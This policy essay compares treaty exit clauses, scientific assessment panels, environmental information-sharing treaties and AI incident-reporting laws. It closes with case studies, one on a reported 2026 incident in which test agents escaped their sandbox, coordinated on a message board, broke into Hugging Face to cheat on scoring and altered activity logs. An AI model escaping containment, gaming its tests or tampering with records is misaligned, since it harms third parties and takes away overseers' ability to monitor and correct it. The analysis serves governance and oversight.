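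Finke asks how an AI agreement should handle exit, assuming that NATO members and China have capped the compute used for training. He surveyed earlier treaties and found that none listed conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly dealt with withdrawal by individual states. Several arms treaties let a state leave only after "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but each state judges for itself whether this has happened. The United States used such a clause to leave the treaty on missile defences in 2002, as did North Korea to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, though many governments do not recognise North Korea's departure.

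He then compares ways to decide when to relax the cap. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing for a rush. Waiting for a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the cap a reason to cause one. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its conclusion.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, but would have to give four months' notice. That is short for a treaty. In a study of 86 agreements, only about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. Finke includes the right to leave mainly because a country outside the agreement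 might catch up, and would drop it if no such country existed.

Four months' notice of withdrawal is a sensible compromise for a treaty that sets a cap, since a state that feared falling behind would not accept a much longer wait. A treaty that only required reports could ask for a full year, because reporting does not slow a state down. If reports were due every quarter, the other states would then receive about four more before the departing state left. The treaty should also require the departing state to submit a final report on its chips and unreleased models and host a visit from reviewers before its exit takes effect. Some states would refuse, as the United States did with its inventory, but the others would at least know to prepare for the worst.

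## Scientific assessments for governments

A council of experts could judge when it was safe to relax a cap on AI training, but its judgement would have little effect unless governments accepted it. The same problem arises with environmental assessments, and governments have dealt with it in two ways. They help to settle the wording of the experts' summary on climate change, while on the ozone layer they put questions to panels of experts and do not change the answers. In 2025 they created a UN panel on AI that follows neither model closely.

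### How the IPCC writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, does no research of its own. Its authors are scientists, mostly unpaid for this work, who assess what others have published. A major report goes through five steps:

1. Outline: experts draft a plan of the chapters, and the member governments agree it.
2. Authors: governments and other organisations nominate scientists. An elected bureau chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and gender.
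3. Review: outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second.
4. Final draft: governments send written comments on the summary for policymakers, the short part that ministers are most likely to read.
5. Approval: government delegates meet the lead authors and go through the summary line by line. Every sentence needs consensus, and the authors can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. Delegates accept the full report as a whole, without editing it line by line.

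For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and dealt with 78,007 review comments. As Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), authors discuss their disagreements at length instead of voting on them. They express any remaining doubt in fixed terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

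### What governments gain by approving the summary

A government that has approved a finding can't easily dismiss it later. In March 2023, government delegates approved a summary which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 43% below 2019 levels by 2030 and 60% below by 2035. Nine months later, nearly 200 governments, including the main oil exporters, put both figures into their decision at the Dubai climate conference.

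Government approval can also improve the text. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) found that review and approval had usually lengthened recent summaries, by 17% to 53%, often by adding explanations and examples. The summaries shrank only where a topic was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree.

This sense of ownership has limits. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC special report on 1.5°C of warming. That December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026, the United States ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC, despite having approved the panel's summaries for three decades.

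### What approval costs

The most obvious drawback is that the whole process typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024). Governments can also delay the work before it has properly begun. At four meetings between January 2024 and October 2025, they failed to agree on when the next set of reports should appear.

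Governments can also remove uncomfortable findings when they approve a summary. In April 2014, delegates approving a summary in Berlin cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that they had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that topic. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

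Pouget and colleagues mention a broader accusation, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise. There is some evidence of optimism, but governments were not always the cause. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found that sea level was rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's central projection. The 2007 report had left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its projected range because the IPCC did not think the science was good enough to quantify them. Scientists writing about AI could make the same mistake without government pressure, by leaving out a danger because nobody can yet measure it.

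### Three panels for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol obliges its parties to assess their controls at least every four years, and to convene experts beforehand. The work falls to three panels:

| Panel | What it studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The ozone layer and the gases that affect it | Explaining the unexpected CFC-11 emissions |
| Environmental effects | Harm from ultraviolet light to people, crops and materials | Effects on skin cancer and cataracts |
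| Technology and economics | Substitutes, their cost and how soon industry can adopt them | Estimating what the treaty's fund will need in 2027–2029 |

The parties decide what they want to know, and the panels report back. Governments don't approve the answers line by line. 

Governments can also ignore the answers. In November 2026, for example, they set the fund's next budget far below the technology panel's estimate.

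However, the protocol links its controls on chemicals to the panels' assessments. After an assessment, the parties can tighten the controls on chemicals the treaty already covers. These changes, called adjustments, bind every party without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In the first assessment, in 1989, the science panel calculated that even if every country complied, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double from its level of about 3 parts per billion. To repair the ozone layer over Antarctica, countries would have to eliminate CFCs almost entirely, along with two solvents the treaty did not cover, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The technology panel reported that industry could cut its use of the main CFCs by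 more than 95% by 2000.

In London in June 1990, the parties adjusted the protocol to end CFC production by 2000. They also amended it to phase out carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005. The panels showed which other chemicals mattered and that the timetable was realistic. They did not create the political will for these changes, since the European Community and the United States had both called for a CFC phase-out in March 1989.

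The panels can also work quickly. In November 2018 the parties asked them about the unexplained CFC-11 emissions, and a task force of the technology panel delivered its first report about six months later.

### The UN panel on AI

The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution *A/RES/79/325*. The panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and can add short thematic briefs. It can therefore tell governments that a method of testing models is unreliable, but not which law to pass. Its mandate excludes military AI.

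The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years from February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Three UN bodies (the telecommunications agency ITU, UNESCO and the office for digital technologies) reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The members serve as individuals and include two Americans and two Chinese, but the US government still objected. Inquirer Plus quotes an American diplomat who criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies.

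The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how governments settled on this design. Developing countries wanted a channel through which governments could guide the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed it. The resolution left the working rules vague, and the panel, unlike the IPCC, has no assembly of governments to set them. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, is not a neutral observer, since he had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. But he also points out that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company, which should worry both sides.

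### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. In between, its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the text represents a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. Its main findings include:

- Concentration: the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.
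- Speed: in one study, the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.
- Testing: developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share.
- Rules: more than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes, but they rarely measure real-world effects.
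- Participation: 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

The panel's central theme is an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may arrive too late for them to act. The panel also lists questions it can't yet answer with confidence, including whether time saved on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies and how far AI makes it easier for terrorists to cause a pandemic.

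Three months is very little time for a review of this breadth. Much of the report will be familiar to specialists, but it is more useful to the many governments that have none. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report leaves unclear how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. The objection is fair, since no government reviews the panel's findings. The panel could answer much of it by publishing its members' interests and its rules for handling conflicts of interest.

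### The first thematic brief

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on AI agents, prompted by the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer. The brief combined a case study of the incident with wider research on agents that pursue unintended goals. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the finding that humans could lose control of an AI system if it has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present in this case.

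The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it drew a more serious one about current training methods, which can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They think the agents did what their developer had built them to do, and that a language model's written reasoning is poor evidence of motives. They would have put far more weight on making companies legally liable for harm.

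They are right that a panel can steer a debate through its choice of case, and that words such as "sacrifice" can lead readers to imagine a human mind. But both explanations can be true. A company at fault for weak security may also have trained agents that look for ways around it. A court that made the company pay would still need experts to explain how to prevent a repeat.

The panel released the brief about two months after the incident, faster than any IPCC procedure would have allowed. The brief received less scrutiny as a result and was labelled an "advance unedited version".

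### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel must present its findings there. It can also update governments up to twice a year and hear their views, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out, so delegates can hardly have had time to study it. The second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. The panel's first full annual report should be ready by then.

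As well as hosting a discussion, the co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027. The first co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, so even a short agreed list of priorities would be progress.

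### The International AI Safety Report

A separate group of scientists was assessing AI before the UN panel existed. Governments commissioned its International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, because the scientists thought a year was too long to wait. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each named an adviser.

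The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks. The authors accept research that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it good enough, since much of the best work on AI never is. Governments' advisers comment on drafts, but the authors have the final say. Ireland's adviser recorded a concern in the interim report that its tone was "excessively negative".

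| | Role of governments | Main reports | May recommend action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Agree the outline and approve the summary | Every five to seven years | No |
| Ozone panels | Set the questions and act on the answers | Every four years, with technology reports each year | Yes, on some technical matters such as exemptions |
| UN panel on AI | Appointed the members and hear the findings | Every year, with briefs | No |
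| International AI Safety Report | Name advisers | About every year, with updates | No |

### One assessment or two?

In 2024, before the UN had settled its plans, Pouget and colleagues called for two assessments. They argued that no single process could be fast, technically deep, open to every country and politically accepted. They proposed that the UN run a slow, broad assessment with governments closely involved, much like the IPCC, and that a separate body led by scientists report every year on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might water down the discussion of risk without gaining the political support that governments' involvement brings.

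The UN later built something close to what they had warned against. There are now two yearly reports by independent scientists and none approved by governments. The two efforts overlap considerably. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report's "evidence dilemma".

The drawbacks of parallel assessments strengthen the case for a single one. Bommasani argues that parallel efforts help produce evidence but can make consensus harder to reach, because they pull experts towards separate conclusions. A minister who dislikes one report can cite the other. Two reports also compete for funding and for the few qualified authors.

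Still, merging the UN panel and the Safety Report now would be a mistake. The United States has rejected the UN panel's authority, and a future British government could lose interest in the Safety Report. If they stay separate, one could continue if the other collapsed. A better way to reduce duplication is for the UN panel to rely on the Safety Report for technical risks and spend its own time on subjects the report leaves out, such as jobs, languages and access to computing power.

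Adding line-by-line approval by governments would do more harm than good. Governments removed the income charts in Berlin, and under the same process they might have removed the sentence about American and Chinese computing power. They could gain some ownership of the panel's work with less harm by agreeing each year on a list of questions for it and replying publicly to its answers.

### What published evidence leaves out

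The IPCC also relies on other people's data, but that data is plentiful because governments pay for weather stations, satellites and emission inventories regardless of what the IPCC does. The UN panel has no comparable supply of data on AI. Its mandate does not let it compel companies to hand over data, and the most important facts concern models that companies have not released.

Delays make the problem worse. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before release, outsiders need three months to test it and publish their results, and a panel takes three months to write its report. The report would describe a model that was finished a year earlier. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, the newest internal models could by then complete tasks 3.3 to 8 times as long as those the model in the report could complete.

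A body that gathered data could shorten this delay. It would also learn about failed tests, which companies have little reason to publish. It could ask every developer the same question each quarter, so that a change in the answers reflected a change in the technology. The government reporting form outlined earlier includes the date each unreleased model came into use. If six models had been in use for 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 7 months before release, the body could publish the median, 3 months, without identifying any company. The panel could then say how far its published evidence lagged behind the models in use.

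The panel should probably not have the power to demand data, because companies would treat its scientists as inspectors and speak to them less freely. In the ozone treaty, the secretariat collects the parties' figures and the panels interpret them, and that division would suit AI too. A global AI observatory, versions of which have been proposed, would be a similar supplier of data.

### How often should assessments appear?

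At the same rates of progress, the tasks AI can complete would become 1.3 to 1.7 times as long in three months. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, even the slower rate would multiply their length by more than a thousand. The trend will probably not hold for that long, but a six-year-old assessment of AI capabilities would still be too outdated to be useful.

Some subjects move more slowly. Economists need several years of data to tell whether AI is lowering wages, so a quarterly report on the question would mostly record noise. A sensible schedule would be a few pages of figures on AI capabilities every quarter, a brief within weeks of a serious event, and a full report each year. If governments want a text they have approved, they could negotiate a short one every three years, which is roughly the cycle the UN's biodiversity panel uses.

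### A technology panel for AI

Much of the debate about an "IPCC for AI" assumes that governments mainly need a shared account of the risks. They also need to know what they can do about them, and here the ozone treaty's technology panel is the better model. Governments could ask an AI version questions such as:

- Which tests can still measure a model's abilities if it recognises that it is being tested?
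- How much would it cost a data centre to keep a register of chip use that outsiders could check?
- Which safeguards have stopped agents from leaving a test environment, and which have failed?
- How soon could developers adopt a given safeguard without withdrawing their current products?

Experts can answer these questions without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The answers would also be easier to turn into rules than a general warning.

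There are good objections to modelling an AI panel on the ozone panel. The ozone panel advises parties that already have binding limits to adjust, while an AI panel would for now advise governments that have none. The subject of AI risk is also less settled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts have not agreed what that is. Engineers can estimate the risk from a nuclear reactor by listing the ways it might fail, but nobody can yet write such a list for a general-purpose AI model. An AI panel would often have to admit this limitation and give ranges instead of single figures.

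Conflicts of interest are the most serious difficulty. Many of the ozone panel's experts come from industry, because companies know what a substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical costs and whether it works. This was tolerable partly because some companies stood to gain from selling the substitutes. AI developers have less to gain from new safeguards, and a large developer might favour rules that only it could afford to follow. An AI panel would still need their engineers, but it could keep them in a minority, bar them from chairing it, publish their shareholdings and pay all its members from a common fund.

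The UN panel could test the idea without a new mandate, since it already plans a brief on how well different governance instruments work. For regular advice, governments would need a standing group with its own staff. The answer about CFC-11 took six months, which was quick, but governments might need an answer about a new AI safeguard in six weeks. Experts could meet that deadline only if they had already been appointed.

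## Sharing information between reports: registers, advance notices and incident alerts

Regular reports, even quarterly ones, are too slow to alert experts on standby to an emergency, so some environmental treaties require governments to share certain facts as they arise. Governments post decisions in a shared database, warn importers about dangerous chemicals, publish how much named factories pollute, and alert their neighbours to industrial accidents. These channels are the closest environmental models for sharing information about AI incidents.

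### The Biosafety Clearing-House

The Cartagena Protocol is the biodiversity convention's agreement on living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered maize. Its 173 parties share information through the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database where they post decisions and data for one another. For seeds and other organisms that will enter the environment, the procedure has four steps:

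1. Before the first shipment, the exporter or its government sends the importing government a written notification, including a risk assessment.
2. The importing government acknowledges it within 90 days.
3. Within 270 days of receiving the notification, the importing government approves the shipment, refuses it, or asks for more information or time. Silence does not count as consent.
4. It sends its decision to the exporter and posts it in the clearing-house. It also posts a summary of the risk assessment.

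Crops for food, animal feed or processing follow a shorter procedure. A government that approves one for domestic use posts the decision to the clearing-house within 15 days, and other countries then decide about imports under their own laws. If an organism escapes and could cause serious harm across a border, the government must notify the countries at risk as well as the clearing-house.

The database holds thousands of records. Most of the decisions concern food and feed, because governments have seldom used the full procedure. African governments have posted far fewer decisions than those in other regions, partly because few of them have approved any modified crops. The United States, Argentina and Canada, three of the biggest growers of modified crops, never joined the protocol, although countries outside it may post records. The treaty's compliance committee has also found that some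 governments mentioned decisions in their national reports but had not posted them. An empty page, like a blank cell in an ozone report, is therefore ambiguous, because the government may have made no decisions or may have failed to post them.

Each genetically modified plant has a nine-character code, so an official can find every country's decision on the same maize even if companies sell it under different names. A similar code would be especially useful for AI. Governments could assign one to each version of a model and attach test results, restrictions and incidents to it, so that a ministry with no testers of its own could look up what others had found.

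### The Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. A national ban sets off this sequence:

1. The government notifies the secretariat within 90 days of the ban or severe restriction taking effect.
2. Within six months, secretariat staff check that the notification is complete and send a summary to all parties.
3. When complete notifications about the same chemical have come from two of the convention's seven regions, a committee of 31 experts reviews them and may recommend listing the chemical.
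4. The conference of the parties decides by consensus whether to list it.
5. After a listing, each party has nine months to say whether it will accept imports, refuse them or set conditions.
6. The secretariat circulates the answers every six months. Exporting governments then have six months to make their companies respect them.

A country that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own market, so it can't use the treaty to protect a local producer. Even if the treaty doesn't list a chemical, a government that bans it at home while its companies still export it must warn each importing country before the first shipment of every year.

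Listing a chemical doesn't ban it, but producing countries often resist listing as if it did. The experts recommended listing chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, but a few governments blocked the listing at every conference from 2006 to 2025. Others have blocked the listing of the weedkiller paraquat since 2013. In 2023 a proposal to let a large majority list such chemicals separately failed to win enough votes. After the 2025 conference the list contained 57 chemicals.

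The consensus rule has done less damage to the earlier steps. Secretariat staff circulate the summary of a national ban whether or not anybody objects, so an importing country can still learn that others have banned paraquat. An AI alert system should likewise send warnings without a vote. AI regulators have no such channel. When Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and South Korea suspended new downloads of it in early 2025, neither had a treaty office through which to send its reasons to every other regulator.

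### Public registers of factory pollution

The Kyiv Protocol to the Aarhus Convention had 38 parties in July 2023. It requires large factories, power stations, mines and farms to tell their national authority every year how much of each of 86 pollutants they release. A site typically has to report mercury, for example, if it releases more than 10 kilograms a year into the air. The authority must publish the figures for each named site online within 15 months of the end of the reporting year.

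Most of the research concerns an older American register, the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after the chemical disaster at Bhopal, India. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported releases more than others in their industries.

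Reported releases can fall much faster than real ones. Under the American rules, a factory that uses a chemical without making or processing it must report only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 and releases 3,800. Its reported releases drop from 4,000 pounds to nothing, while its real releases fall by 5%. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that factories dropping below the reporting threshold could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

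Some of the reports may also have been wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match the change in the readings. The figures for lead and nitric acid contained patterns of digits that suggested inaccurate reporting.

Drinking water reports provide better evidence that publicity changes behaviour. From 1998, American water suppliers had to report contaminants to their customers, and the larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) found that Massachusetts suppliers required to mail reports cut their violations by 30 to 44%. Inspectors and customers could both understand a violation, and suppliers could not avoid reporting by serving slightly less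 water.

A public register of AI incidents would probably put similar pressure on companies. It would also tempt them to classify events as just below the reporting threshold, so reviewers would need to check a sample of the events that companies decided not to report.

### Warning neighbours about industrial accidents

In November 1986, firefighters at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish far downstream in other countries. The disaster was one reason European governments agreed the 1992 convention on industrial accidents with effects across borders.

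Before any accident, each government identifies sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance, and notifies neighbouring countries of those sites if an accident there could affect them. It also names a contact point that can receive messages at any hour. If an accident happens or is imminent, the government must alert the affected countries "without delay". The alert gives the time and place, the type and size of the accident, the substances involved if known, and the likely effects. Officials send updates as they learn more, so the first alert doesn't have to wait for a full investigation.

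River warning systems depend heavily on people using them. In January 2000 a dam at a Romanian gold works broke and released about 100,000 cubic metres of water containing cyanide. Romanian officials alerted Hungary through the Danube countries' warning system, and people downstream had time to close water intakes. UN investigators concluded that the warnings had reduced the damage, although Hungary estimated that 1,240 tonnes of fish had died.

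Fish began dying in the Polish part of the Oder in late July 2022. Poland and Germany had an alarm plan for the river, but it depended on someone sending a warning. German officials learned of the problem around 9 August from dead fish on their side, before Poland had formally warned them.

### What companies may keep secret

All four treaties allow some secrecy, but they divide the decision differently.

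| Treaty | What may stay secret | What must not | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol | Commercial details that the applicant marks as confidential | The applicant's name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment and emergency plans | The importing government, after consulting the applicant |
| Rotterdam Convention | Other commercial data that parties exchange | The evidence behind a ban, safety data sheets, precautions and a summary of toxicity tests | The parties exchanging the data |
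| Kyiv Protocol | Commercial, defence and some other information | No fixed list, but the register must state what kind of information is missing and why | The national authority, which must read the exceptions narrowly |
| Industrial accidents convention | Trade secrets and security information protected by national law | No fixed list | The country where the accident happened |

The Cartagena list is the best starting point for AI. It allows secrecy for the techniques that make a product valuable, but not for the facts that other people need to protect themselves. An AI version would make public the developer's name, a general description of the model, a summary of the danger and any protective steps. Companies could withhold training methods, code and the exact route an attack took.

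If the reporting form outlined earlier combined its "confidential" code with the Kyiv rule on marking gaps, readers would also learn whether the missing text was a trade secret or information useful to an attacker. The accidents convention's rule would be the weakest of these for AI, because the government most embarrassed by an incident would decide what its neighbours learned.

### AI incident rules in late 2026

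No treaty currently requires governments to tell one another about AI incidents. The main duties fall on companies:

| Rule | Events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for the most capable models | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model | 5 days | |
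| | Deaths | 10 days | |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days | |
| California | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, with some definitions matching California's | 72 hours | The Department of Financial Services |

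The EU's deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved. Companies then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These specific deadlines come from the code, as the AI Act only requires companies to report "without undue delay". The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. The Act has separate deadlines for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules on those uses until December 2027.

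California defines incidents narrowly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not in tests designed to provoke deception. The state can pass reports to the federal government, but they are exempt from California's public records law, as Sidley notes. The public will get an annual summary. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027.

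New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both developers and the public will be able to report incidents. According to IRMI, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The state office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer could soon have to report a single event on different forms to three American states and the EU.

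The OECD published a common format for AI incident reports in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, and governments can choose whether to use it. The OECD also runs an incident monitor that automatically collects cases from news stories. The monitor separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. It is useful for tracking public harms such as scams, but it misses events that news outlets don't report.

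In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information privately with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Engineers can speak more openly there than in a public report. But the forum doesn't include Chinese developers or governments, so a warning may reach only a handful of American companies.

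### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and each was supposed to stay in an isolated environment. Some escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

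The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

METR did not investigate how OpenAI responded. The dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report, although Hugging Face's announcement was public at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
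| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the network; the on-call team decided not to stop it | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a software server, and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog | OpenAI's responders and JFrog |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
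| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published reports | The public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. But when Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, about 55 days had passed since an OpenAI team first saw agents use a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July.

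The existing laws would have done little to shorten this delay. California's law did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), because nobody had died or been injured. The EU's code includes cyberattacks involving a model, so it might have required a report within five days. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the one that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Lawyers could dispute whether the EU's rules apply to that model.

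OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The most useful change would be to require companies to report near misses. If they had been required to report within 72 hours whenever an agent got onto the internet without permission, a report would have been due by 29 May, six weeks before the attack. The report might not have changed the outcome, since OpenAI's fixes in early July failed when agents found another flaw, but someone outside the company would have had a chance to ask why the tests were continuing.

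The investigation also shows why companies should secure evidence quickly. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the activity records METR examined, though only on a small scale. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid but with free use of its models, and could read more than a thousand unredacted records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed, except where noted in the text. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed to facts that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

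METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have this concern, because they would not need an invitation.

### The cryptography disclosure

Five months later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had not yet harmed anyone. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when.

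Anthropic had handled a similar discovery differently in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without putting anyone at risk. The December weaknesses were in algorithms that people rely on, and a full description could have helped attackers before organisations replaced those algorithms.

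Withholding the methods was therefore reasonable, but the way the news came out was confusing. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, trace the sequence:

- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic described a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said it was impractical.
- On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive networks to move to those newer standards immediately. In a joint statement with two other offices the same day, the NSA said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
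- On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI explained that their discoveries did not affect the newer standards.

On Wednesday, readers could easily have concluded that the government was telling them to adopt the standards Anthropic had just attacked. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency had to explain on Thursday that the two discoveries were separate. His agency had heard about the new threat from its American partner through classified channels.

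Most other countries use the same cryptography, but no agreement entitled them to a warning. The companies have not published their dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the US government knew before anyone else did.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that independent cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk. He also wants the government to speak through NIST, its civilian standards agency, instead of the NSA. This second point is especially strong because the NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it can gain from weaknesses that others have not fixed. Even if it behaved perfectly in this case, foreign governments would have good reason to doubt its advice on what they need to know.

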